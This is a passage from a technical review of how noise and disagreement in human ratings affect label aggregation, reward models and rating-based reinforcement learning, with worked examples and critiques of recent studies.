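The left side gives the odds that the rater chooses point k over the point below it. These odds rise with the item's score θₙ and fall with the question's difficulty δᵢ, the rater's severity αⱼ and the threshold τₖ. One extra unit of severity cuts the odds of the higher point to 37% of what they were. Thresholds that are out of order suggest that the scale has more points than it needs, as in Kutscher and Eid's study. In the hate-speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol use, several questions with five answer options worked better for human raters after the options were merged into two.

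*VetScore* (2026) uses a severity model for ratings of how harmful false veterinary advice could be, because its annotators differed systematically (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.467). The model's estimates of how strict each annotator was had a reliability of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for its estimates of how harmful each claim was, because each annotator rated many claims but each claim got few ratings.

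Most such models assume that each rater's severity stays constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption. The workers who rated robot clips became more generous or harsher within half an hour, so a single severity value for each worker would have fitted their ratings poorly.

### Modelling each rater's mistakes

A severity model can't describe a rater who often confuses two particular labels, or who answers "about the same" to avoid choosing. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method gives each rater a confusion matrix, which records how often the rater gives each label for each true label. Nobody knows the true labels, so the method estimates each item's true label from the votes and the current matrices, re-estimates the matrices from those labels, and repeats until neither changes much.

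In an invented comparison of two answers, A and B, each has a 40% chance of being better before any votes, and a tie has a 20% chance. Rater 1 votes for A, and raters 2 and 3 vote for B.

| True label | Chance that rater 1 says A | Chance that rater 2 or 3 says B | Prior × three votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0288 | 68% |
| Tie | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0036 | 8% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0100 | 24% |

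The reliable rater's judgement outweighs those of the two unreliable ones. In the second step, this comparison counts as 0.68 of a case in which A was better and rater 1 said so, 0.24 of a case in which rater 1 was wrong, and so on.

The method suits short scales because, as *AGORA* (2026) points out, it needs k(k − 1) probabilities per rater for a scale with k points. Three labels need 6, a 0–10 scale needs 110, and a 0–100 scale needs 10,100, far more than anyone could estimate from a few dozen ratings. The method also treats quality as a set of separate classes, which is wrong if quality varies continuously, and assumes that a rater is equally accurate on easy and hard items. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, found that the standard model misses features of real rating data, and added effects for each item's difficulty.

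### Training a language model on estimated reliability

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026), Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference training. They reduced every judgement to three labels (A, tie or B), estimated each rater's matrix and the most likely true label, and dropped pairs whose most likely label was a tie. A rater's reliability is the average of the matrix's diagonal, which holds the rater's chance of giving the right label for each of the three true labels.

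They also gave each remaining pair a weight. If P is the reliability-weighted share of votes for one side, ignoring ties, and H(P) is the entropy of the split, from 0 to 1, then

weight = ½ × (tanh(1 − H(P)) + 1)

This weight multiplies the pair's training loss. Under the formula, it ranges only from 0.50 to 0.88, although Huang and colleagues describe disputed pairs as getting minimal weight. A pair with a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51, which is 58% of the weight of a unanimous pair.

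The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with three methods (DPO, SimPO and a variant called IPO) on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 identified raters. The other dataset, from HelpSteer2, has 11,824 pairs but no rater identities, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one rater. Two benchmarks measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of older GPT-4 models. Adding the reliability method improved 32 of the 36 results, 15 of them significantly.

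For Llama with DPO on MultiPref, Huang and colleagues also tested the parts separately.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Votes marked as unsure removed | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Weights only | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Estimated labels only | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Estimated labels and weights | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the gain came from the estimated labels, which fits the narrow range of the weights. The labels changed mainly by turning disputed pairs into ties. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2, so the new method trained on 19% fewer MultiPref pairs than ordinary DPO did. (Training time also fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues credit cleaner data and the weighting, but the missing pairs account for all of it.)

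The improvement might therefore come from leaving out close calls, without knowing which raters are reliable. The test that removed unsure votes doesn't settle this, because it removed only 4% of the votes. A better control would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those with the most evenly split votes.

The largest gains came where ordinary training had failed. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. The reliability method raised it to 26.1%, which is still worse than not training. The smaller gains are fragile. DPO with the reliability method scored between 44.3% and 46.6% on Arena-Hard, depending on how steeply the weights rose with agreement, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. Huang and colleagues also trained with only one random seed.

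Some of the reliability scores are also doubtful, because most of the MultiPref raters who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs. A severity model with a penalty would have pulled the estimates for these raters towards the average, but here they were treated as bad raters.

### Correcting away a minority view

All of these methods can mistake a minority's opinion for error. Suppose one person in five recognises a phrase as a slur. In a random panel of five, they form a majority about 6% of the time, and in a panel of 25, less than 0.1%. Under majority vote, adding raters therefore makes the phrase more likely to be labelled harmless. With an average, the minority's ratings still shift the score a little, and keeping the full set of ratings preserves the disagreement.

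The corrections can make this worse. If people who recognise the slur rate many posts as harmful, standardising subtracts their higher average, and a severity model treats them as strict. A confusion matrix model goes further. It estimates that they are often "wrong" and gives their votes less weight on every other post too, and it can't detect that the other four are the ones making the mistake. Huang and colleagues say that their latent preference isn't meant to impose one correct answer, but their method gives the least weight to creative and subjective requests, where people have the most room to differ legitimately.

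*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives in this way, particularly on toxicity and safety. Keeping the individual ratings makes the loss visible, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three models on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. The models were right on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed about and 55–58% of the disputed ones. Their overall accuracy of about 70% hid this gap. Some gap is unavoidable, since the label of a disputed post is uncertain. But the gap was largest, at 28 percentage points, for the model with a separate output for each annotator, which should have coped best with different views.

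## How rating noise enters a reward model

After combining its raters' labels, a project trains a reward model on them by minimizing a loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit the labels. The choice of loss determines how far apart the scale points are in the learned reward and affects which of the raters' errors cancel out.

### Three ways to fit graded labels

The simplest loss treats a rating as a number. If an answer has the rating z and the model gives it the score r, then

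squared error = (r − z)²

Over many similar answers, the loss is smallest when r is their average rating. The loss treats the scale points as evenly spaced, so going from 1 to 2 counts as the same improvement as going from 6 to 7.

An ordinal likelihood drops that assumption. It is the cut-point model again, except that training estimates the cut points from the ratings. If c(k) is the cut point between k and k + 1, the standard version, as Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, present it, is

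P(z ≤ k) = σ(c(k) − r)

loss = −log[σ(c(z) − r) − σ(c(z − 1) − r)]

where σ is the logistic function. The square brackets contain the probability of the rating that the person actually gave. Suppose the cut points on either side of a 5 are 0.5 and 2. An answer with a score of 1 then gets a 5 with probability σ(1) − σ(−0.5) = 0.73 − 0.38 = 0.35. Training estimates the cut points jointly with everything else, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) explains, and doesn't just read them off from how often people used each point. The spacing can be uneven, but the model still assumes that all raters share the same cut points and are equally noisy everywhere on the scale. (*Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a related model, with boundaries between rating classes and a parameter for noisy labels.)

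The third loss is for comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). A plain choice gives a label q of 1 or 0, and a soft label can be anything in between:

loss = −q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is log(q / (1 − q)), so choosing the values of q also sets the spacing. One scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues cite uses values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for its four labels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". The corresponding gaps are 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the gap for the strongest preference is nearly five times as large as the gap for the weakest. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers are arbitrary, and so are the fixed margins and weights that other projects have used with HelpSteer data.

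Their alternative applies the ordinal likelihood to comparisons, with r_A − r_B in place of r. They trained three base models on each of two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and measured how often the reward models scored the better of two answers higher on two benchmarks. The ordinal likelihood with symmetric cut points had the highest average in 7 of these 12 tests. Across models and datasets, it beat the best of the simpler losses by about 1.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 1.0 on the other. Learning the spacing between cut points seems to help a little, but not reliably.

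Afsharrad and colleagues also argue that the cut points have to be learned during training. Reward models that had cut points added after training predicted the exact label for only 11–16% of test pairs, compared with 30% for models trained jointly with their cut points. But picking one of the seven labels at random would be right 14% of the time, so the added cut points probably fitted badly, and the comparison is weak evidence that joint training is necessary.

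### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction. A rater's severity can cause either kind of error, depending on how raters are assigned to items.

Suppose answer A deserves a 5 on a seven-point scale and answer B deserves a 4. Strict raters score everything one point too low, and lenient raters score everything one point too high. In one of the four possible combinations, a strict rater scores A and a lenient rater scores B. The data then contain a 4 for A and a 5 for B, so the worse answer appears to be better.

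| Rater of A | Rater of B | Recorded ratings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 4 and 3 | +1 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 6 and 5 | +1 |
| Strict | Lenient | 4 and 5 | −1 |
| Lenient | Strict | 6 and 3 | +3 |

If all four rows are equally common, the average gap is the correct +1, so a model trained with squared error on enough such ratings will learn the right scores. If the project first turns the ratings into choices, A wins three times out of four and the learned gap is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1. The order is still right, but the size of the gap depends on how much raters differ in severity. Having the same person rate both answers leaves only the first two rows.

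Reward models are rarely trained on many ratings of the same answer, so rating errors have to cancel out across similar answers. They don't if stricter raters tend to rate certain kinds of answers. Suppose lenient raters score one point too high and strict raters one point too low, and lenient raters handle 80% of the poems and 20% of the computer code, while strict raters handle the rest. Poems then score 0.6 points too high on average and code 0.6 too low, so a model trained with squared error learns that poems are 1.2 points better than equally good code. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would make that estimate more precise without removing the error.

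Errors that raters share can also survive averaging. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label under prolonged stress may start to reward different things. These effects act like extra noise if they are independent and centred on each person's usual judgement. But if one state is common throughout a project and always shifts ratings in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove its effect, even when the raters never influence each other.

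In an invented example, a warm answer has a true reward 0.4 below that of a plainer one. Calm raters choose the warm answer 40% of the time. Stressed raters value warmth more, which adds 2 units to the answer's reward in their judgment, and they choose it 83% of the time. If stressed raters supply 30% of the labels, the warm answer is chosen 53% of the time overall, and the reward model learns to score it slightly higher than the plainer one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis and have no measurements of it. They also note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation, not from ranking answers.

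Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method withstands systematic errors, but they tested it mostly on random ones. They moved labels one step up or down with equal probability. When they did this to every label, accuracy on one benchmark was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. A "slightly better" label became "about equal" half the time and "better" the other half, so it was correct on average and never favoured the wrong answer. Only labels at the ends of the scale moved in a consistent direction. Replacing half the labels with random ones did more harm, lowering accuracy to 75.7%. If raters leaned towards whichever answer came first, all the labels would move the same way. Separate cut points for the two directions could correct for this, but the test used symmetric ones.

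### What happens at the ends of the scale

Random errors don't cancel completely on a bounded scale, because raters can't go above the top point or below the bottom one. Suppose raters err by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points with equal probability, and any rating above 7 becomes a 7. An answer that deserves a 7 then gets 5, 6, 7, 7 or 7, an average of 6.4. Averages at the bottom of the scale are pushed up in the same way. Guessing also pulls averages towards the middle, as the last row shows for raters who pick a point at random 20% of the time.

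| Deserved rating | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average with errors of up to two points | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Average with 20% guesses | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

A reward model trained with squared error learns these averages, so its rewards are compressed too. Guessing shrinks every gap to 80% of its true size, which is fairly harmless because developers can adjust for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and shrinking the reward to 80% has the same effect as making that penalty 25% larger. Errors at the end of the scale are harder to undo because they shrink the gap between a 6 and a 7 to 0.6 but leave the gap between a 4 and a 5 unchanged. A well-trained system's outputs should fall in the part of the scale that these errors compress.

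Compression can even reverse the order of two answers if one is harder to judge. Suppose a long answer deserves a 7, but 40% of raters don't read it properly and make guesses that average 4. Its average rating is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8. A short answer that deserves a 6, and that everyone reads properly, averages 6.0.

The ordinal likelihood handles the top of the scale better because it treats a 7 as any value above the last cut point. However, it does not account for guesses separately.

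Comparisons have no ceiling of this kind, but guessing compresses them as well. In the model used in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers A, the observed share is

ηp + (1 − η)/2

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.8, this is 0.82, and the learned gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. With that much guessing, the learned gap can't exceed 2.2, however large the true gap is. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) instead represents an annotator's ability as a number β that multiplies the true gap. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they become perfect. Lower ability shrinks all gaps by the same factor. In both models the better answer still wins more often, as long as annotators do better than chance.

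### When finer labels provably help

Liu and colleagues have the most direct theoretical argument for finer labels. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, they start from the soft-label loss and a condition they call marginal unbiasedness. Turn each label into a number Z, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". The condition is that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer:

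E[Z | x, A, B] = σ(r\*(x, A) − r\*(x, B))

Here x is the prompt and r\* is the true reward. Individual labels can be wrong as long as their average is right. When raters only choose between two responses, this is the usual Bradley-Terry assumption.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A. Each row below shows labels that satisfy the condition, since they all average 0.6.

| Labels allowed | Labels given | Variance |
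|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 in 80%, 1 in 20% | 0.04 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.5 in 60%, 0.75 in 40% | 0.015 |

The result concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a type of model can fit noise. Give each training example a random plus or minus sign, εᵢ, and find the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

complexity = E[max over r of (1/n) Σ εᵢ × lossᵢ]

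A type of model that can closely fit random signs can also fit noise in the training labels. Low complexity limits how much higher a model's loss can be on new data than on its training data.

The theorem assumes that both the fine and the coarse labels are marginally unbiased, and that randomly rounding the fine label, in a way that preserves the average, could have produced the coarse one. For example, 0.75 would become 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. Under these assumptions, the complexity with fine labels is no higher than with coarse ones.

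If Δ is the gap between the two scores, the soft-label loss is log(1 + e^Δ) − ZΔ, which is a straight line in Z. The maximum of many straight lines is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, random variation in Z can only raise the average of that maximum or leave it unchanged. Rounding adds such variation, and finer labels remove it.

When graded labels are compared with plain choices, the second assumption always holds, because rounding an unbiased label to 0 or 1 at random gives exactly the choices that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Unbiased graded labels are therefore never worse than plain choices by this measure, however noisy they are. This doesn't settle whether long scales make people less accurate, because extra errors on a bounded scale tend to pull the average towards the middle, which biases the labels.

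In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer labels produced better reward models, both on data similar to the training data and on different data. Including a certain proportion of tied pairs also helped. The ICML summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* explains that someone who finds two answers equally good but has to pick one adds noise whichever they choose. Training on ties also teaches the model to score the two answers equally, which is a reason to keep the ties that HelpSteer3's developers left out of training. However, the labels in Liu and colleagues' experiments came from an existing reward model and were generated in a way that satisfied the condition. The experiments therefore confirm that finer labels help if the condition holds, but can't show whether people's labels satisfy it.

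### Raters who lean one way

If B's confident tone sways the raters of the same pair, where 60% of people prefer A, each rater moves one step towards B on the five-label scale. The labels become 0.25 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%, averaging 0.35. The learned gap is then −0.62 instead of the correct +0.41, so the model wrongly scores B above A.

The variance is still 0.015, so the labels look as precise as before. Finer labels can also still lower the complexity, because that argument needs only the link between the fine and coarse labels. The complexity limits how far a model's loss on new labels exceeds its loss on the training labels, but the new labels would be biased in the same direction, so a finer scale helps the model learn the raters' mistake more accurately.

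The condition can also fail even if the raters are unbiased, because the numbers attached to the labels may be wrong. If "slightly better" counts as 0.75 but only 60% of people would agree with the choice, the learned gap is 1.1 instead of 0.41. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer this answer. This gives the label a definite meaning that projects could check by asking more people, but it also changes the annotators' task from stating their own preference to predicting other people's.

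Such predictions wouldn't remove a lean that most people share. If 65% of the population falls for the confident answer, a rater who predicts this is correct, and the labels measure popularity without bias. They are biased only if the reward is meant to measure something else, such as accuracy. The crowd panels that rated climate articles had the same problem, since they agreed closely with one another but much less with the scientists.

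### When comparing beats scoring

Comparisons avoid differences in raters' severity, but each one provides less information than a precise score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues studied this trade-off in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014). In their model, a score is the item's quality plus noise with variance V_s. A comparison shows which of two items comes out ahead after noise with variance V_c is added to the difference in their quality.

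Their theorem assumes that all the noise is independent and normally distributed, that every quality lies between −B and B, and that B and V_c are known. People make n judgements of d items, with n large, and score every item or compare every pair equally often. For the best possible method in the worst case, the mean squared error per item is

scoring: V_s × d/n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × V_c × d/n and (5/κ²) × V_c × d/n

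where κ = Φ(2B/√V_c) × (1 − Φ(2B/√V_c)) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n. Which method is better therefore depends on the noise and the range of qualities, and not on how many items or judgements there are.

Comparing is guaranteed to beat scoring if (5/κ²)V_c is less than V_s, and scoring is guaranteed to beat comparing if 0.0008κV_c is more than V_s. These guarantees are too weak to use. If qualities run from −1 to 1, the first applies only when the noise in scores has a standard deviation of at least 33. Shah and colleagues say the bounds are loose and leave the exact boundary to later work.

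For items of similar quality, the standard large-sample approximation puts the error from comparing at about 0.79 × V_c × d/n, so comparing gives a smaller error than scoring if V_c is less than about 1.27 V_s. If a rater compares two items by privately scoring each and picking the higher, V_c is 2V_s, which is above this limit. Comparing is still better if seeing the items side by side removes more than about 36% of that noise. It is also better if scores come from different people whose severity varies enough, because severity adds to V_s but not to V_c. The variance in severity has to be more than about 57% of the variance of the other noise.

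Experiments suggest that comparing items produces less noise than giving each one a number. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) gave each of seven tasks to 100 Mechanical Turk workers, who either compared items or gave each one a number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed.

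| Task | Direct comparisons | Comparisons derived from numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

Direct comparisons did better on six tasks, though by only two to four points on four of them. (The 2014 version gave 46% for the distances derived from numbers, which would have made that difference by far the largest.) Workers also finished the comparison tasks in roughly half the time. But those tasks showed the items in pairs, so if each item appeared once, workers gave half as many answers and spent about as long on each comparison as on each number.

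Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from five workers' answers. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with numerical answers. For spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of answers were about equally noisy, the errors were 0.358 and 0.350. The researchers recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. Ratings of behaviour seldom have known answers, so the choice would have to rest on agreement between raters.

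### What scores keep when everyone's scale differs

In Shah and colleagues' model, reviewers do not differ in severity beyond independent noise. By contrast, Wang and Shah assume only that each reviewer gives better items higher scores. Under that assumption, if two items of different quality are randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each, their randomised rule picks the better item more than half the time.

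The rule must be partly random, because Wang and Shah also prove that no deterministic rule is better than a coin toss for every possible pair of scales. The proof uses a strict reviewer and a lenient one whose scores never overlap. The lenient reviewer's item always scores higher, so choosing the item with the higher score is right exactly half the time.

Adding chance to the rule avoids this problem, as the strict and lenient raters from earlier show. When they rate different answers, either the better answer gets a 4 and the worse a 5, or the better gets a 6 and the worse a 3. Always choosing the higher score picks the better answer in only one of these cases. Wang and Shah's rule chooses the higher score with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the gap g between the scores. If w = g/(1 + g), for example, the rule picks the better answer 25% of the time in the first case and 87.5%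 in the second, an average of 56%.

If half the reviewers score one item and half score the other, some combination of reviewers' personal scales makes comparing the means or medians no better than guessing, no matter how many reviewers there are. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, a single reviewer adds as many points as there are reviewers, and the item that person scores always has the higher mean. A bounded scale limits this effect, since one rater among ten on a seven-point scale can move the mean by at most 0.6.

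For longer lists, a method that uses the scores recovers the full ranking more often than any method that uses only which item each reviewer scored higher, provided that each reviewer scores one pair without error, the pairs are assigned at random, and every true ranking is equally likely. This is an argument for keeping the scores even when reviewers' scales differ.

Wang and Shah's rule protects against miscalibrated raters, but it is less accurate than choosing the higher score when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two items, choosing the higher score was always right when both raters reported true values and right half the time when one of them added a full point. Wang and Shah's rule, set to do as well as possible when one rater added a point, was right about 55% of the time in that case and about 63% of the time when both raters were accurate.

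## Training experiments with finer, coarser and noisier feedback

A reward model that predicts people's ratings more accurately doesn't always train a better agent, so several groups have trained agents on different kinds of feedback and measured the agents' behaviour. Most use simulated bodies, such as a two-legged Walker or a four-legged Quadruped, because these tasks come with a hand-written reward. The researchers hide this reward from the agent during training, then use it to score the agent afterwards.

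### A reward model for rating classes

In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, White and colleagues have a person rate short clips of an agent in n classes, which is their word for scale points. The reward model predicts a reward for each moment of a clip and adds these up. White and colleagues then rescale the totals so that the lowest among the rated clips becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a clip's rescaled total is x, and class i runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁, the model's probability that the person chooses class i is

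P(i) = exp[−c(x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−c(x − bⱼ)(x − bⱼ₊₁)]

The product (x − bᵢ)(x − bᵢ₊₁) is negative only if x lies between the class boundaries bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁, so the class containing x is the most likely. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make the person's ratings as probable as possible.

A larger c means a more consistent rater. If all classes are equally wide, the formula amounts to normally distributed noise with a variance of 1/(2c), evaluated at the middle of each class. White and colleagues illustrate it with five equal classes and c = 30. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.129 of the range, almost the same as for the rater in the cut-point examples, and a clip in the middle of the third class is placed in that class 62% of the time. With c = 1, this falls to 22%, barely above the 20% expected from picking at random.

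The boundaries come from how often the person used each class. Suppose someone rates 100 clips and calls 50 bad, 30 neutral and 20 good. The method sorts the clips by predicted total, then puts the first boundary halfway between the 50th and 51st clips and the second halfway between the 80th and 81st. The method adapts to a strict rater, but it treats a strict rater the same as one who saw mostly bad clips.

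### More classes with error-free ratings

White and colleagues first tested the method on ratings that a computer calculated from the hidden reward. They divided the range of possible rewards into equal classes and ran each setting ten times, with 1,000 ratings for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Agents did better with more classes on Walker, but on Quadruped they did well with two or three classes and worse with more.

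The decline on Quadruped must come from the learning method, the choice of clips or chance. Confused raters can't explain it, because these ratings contained no errors. Missing information can't either, because six equal classes can be merged into two or three, so a perfect learner that saw the same clips would never do worse with six. White and colleagues suspect the even spacing of the class boundaries. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline to uneven class sizes, which arise because most ratings come early in training, when the agent's behaviour is of uneven quality.

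However, the decline didn't reappear in their own tests. These are the average returns (total rewards) with c = 1.

| Task | Two classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 923 | 931 |
| Quadruped | 149 | 478 |
| Cheetah | 481 | 413 |

Rose and colleagues tried five values of c with each of two versions of the probability formula. Six classes beat two in ten of ten tests on Quadruped, nine of ten on Walker and five of ten on Cheetah, a simulated runner. Other settings mattered as much as the number of classes. On Cheetah with two classes, changing the reward model's activation function (the curve each artificial neuron applies to its input) raised the return from 130 to almost 300. We can therefore learn little about the effect of scale length by comparing lengths at one fixed setting.

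The same group changed its assumption about how noisy the ratings are. Rose and colleagues recommend a c of about 1, but Wu, White and colleagues (2025) used 30 in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*. They also added a second loss that treats each rating as a number, because the original loss doesn't treat a 3 as closer to a 4 than to a 1. The number they use grows with the logarithm of the rating. For clips of 50 steps, the gap between the lowest rating and the second lowest is about 3.3 and the next gap is about 0.7, so the second loss mostly separates the worst clips from the others.

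With 2,000 computer-generated ratings and two to six classes, this version beat the original method on six tasks. With a suitable number of classes, it also beat an agent trained on the true reward. But picking the best of five class counts after seeing the results overstates how well the method would work for someone who had to choose the number in advance.

### A method that uses only the order

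In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor pick one clip from each class, rank the clips by predicted reward, and compare the ranks with the ratings. This method uses no boundaries. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1² + 0² + 1²)/3 = 0.67. An approximate version of ranking lets training reduce this loss gradually.

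On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, the number of classes hardly affected this method's results but strongly affected those of White and colleagues' method. These ratings also came from a computer, so the result supports the view that the learning method causes the declines seen with more classes.

Kharyal and colleagues then moved a share of the ratings one class up or down at random, in a double-pendulum balancing task with four classes. The ranking method did about as well with 80% of its ratings altered as White and colleagues' method did with 10%. The best-fitting rank for a clip is its average rating, so upward and downward errors tend to cancel, as they do with squared error.

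The number of classes can also change during training. In simulations of Walker learning to walk, Kharyal and colleagues began with 16 classes, half of them in the bottom tenth of the reward range because early behaviour is mostly bad, and later merged some to leave ten. This method puts the cut points where the clips are, which Villemaud and colleagues' results support, but the tests of individual features didn't include this method.

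Eight people, seven of whom had a background in computing, also rated clips for this study. They chose their own number of classes and could skip clips they were unsure about. They used an average of 6.2 classes on Reacher and 6.6 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. On Hopper, agents trained with the ranking method reached an average return of 1,410, compared with 724 for White and colleagues' method with the same people's ratings. The gap between human and error-free ratings was small by comparison. Because people chose their own scales, we can't tell how a different number of classes would have affected the results.

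### One expert and twenty beginners

Only one test of White and colleagues' method varied the number of classes with a human rater, and its only rater was an author of the paper. The rater judged clips of Cheetah using two to eight classes, and the researchers did three training runs for each number of classes. Agents learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight.

White and colleagues think ratings become less consistent when there are so many classes that it is hard to give each a clear meaning. They didn't measure consistency, though, and their method can do worse with some numbers of classes even when the ratings are perfect. The pattern could also be due to chance, since two and eight classes would do worst about one time in 21 if the number of classes made no difference. Even if the pattern is real, the ratings came from an expert who knew what the experiment was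 testing, so it is weak evidence about non-experts.

Twenty people who didn't know the tasks took part in a separate study. Each spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. They gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. Each comparison involves two clips, so they got through more clips per minute when comparing (17.4) than when rating (14.0).

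Agents trained on the ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. One participant's ratings of Cheetah produced an agent with a return below −10, while every other agent in the study had a positive return. White and colleagues report that ratings consistently did better than comparisons for the three best participants on each task, but selecting people by their results is a poor way to compare methods. We can't tell from this study whether non-experts should use more than two classes, because none of the participants used more than two.

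### Noise in six kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, studied noise more broadly by simulating six kinds of feedback:

- ratings of a clip from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by an expert agent
- corrections, in which an expert agent does better from the same starting point
- descriptions, which give the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions
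- comparisons of two such descriptions

The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 examples of each kind of feedback and then trained agents on ten tasks. Without noise, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best.

The researchers added normally distributed errors to the ratings, with a standard deviation of 10β points, so β = 0.1 means a typical error of one point. (As printed, the formula limits the error itself to between 1 and 10, which would raise every rating. The limits are presumably meant for the final rating.) For comparisons, they added noise to the rewards, which reverses choices mostly between clips of similar quality. For demonstrations, they added noise to the expert's positions and movements.

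On HalfCheetah and Walker, noise reduced the match between learned and true rewards most for ratings and comparisons, and least for descriptions. On HalfCheetah, agents trained on descriptions also coped best with noise. But the set-up may have favoured descriptions. Each description averages about 50 moments, and the size of its noise depends on the range of rewards in the group. If this is the range within each group, the noise would be small, because similar moments would have similar rewards. Metz and colleagues also acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from real people.

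Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, especially those trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise keeps the reward model from being too confident about nearly equal clips. They also found that how closely a learned reward matched the true one was only weakly related to how well the agent performed. On Ant, a four-legged body, the match was close but the agents did poorly, while on Humanoid, the agents nearly reached expert level with a much looser match. The effect of rating noise on a reward model's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on the agents' behaviour.

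Averaging the predictions of the reward models for all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind on HalfCheetah but was no better than the average kind on Walker. Giving more weight to the more certain models didn't fix failures like the one on Walker. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together.

### Human labels and perfect labels

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared labels from real people with the error-free computer labels that many of these experiments use. They trained Walker to stand, walk and run. For each pair of clips, 50 crowd workers either said which was the better example of the task, or said that both were equally good or that they couldn't tell. The majority answer became the label. In all, 2,033 people took part.

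The crowd's labels were better than the computer's at first. After one round of feedback on identical clips, agents trained on the crowd's labels scored 0.66 for standing, 0.87 for walking and 1.01 for running, compared with 0.54, 0.69 and 0.96 for agents trained on the computer's labels. A score of 1 matches an agent trained on the true reward. The two sets of labels agreed on only 58–75% of the pairs. The crowd called some pairs ties, while the computer's labels always favoured one clip, and Metcalf and colleagues think this explains the crowd's advantage. Their explanation fits Liu and colleagues' finding that ties help train a reward model.

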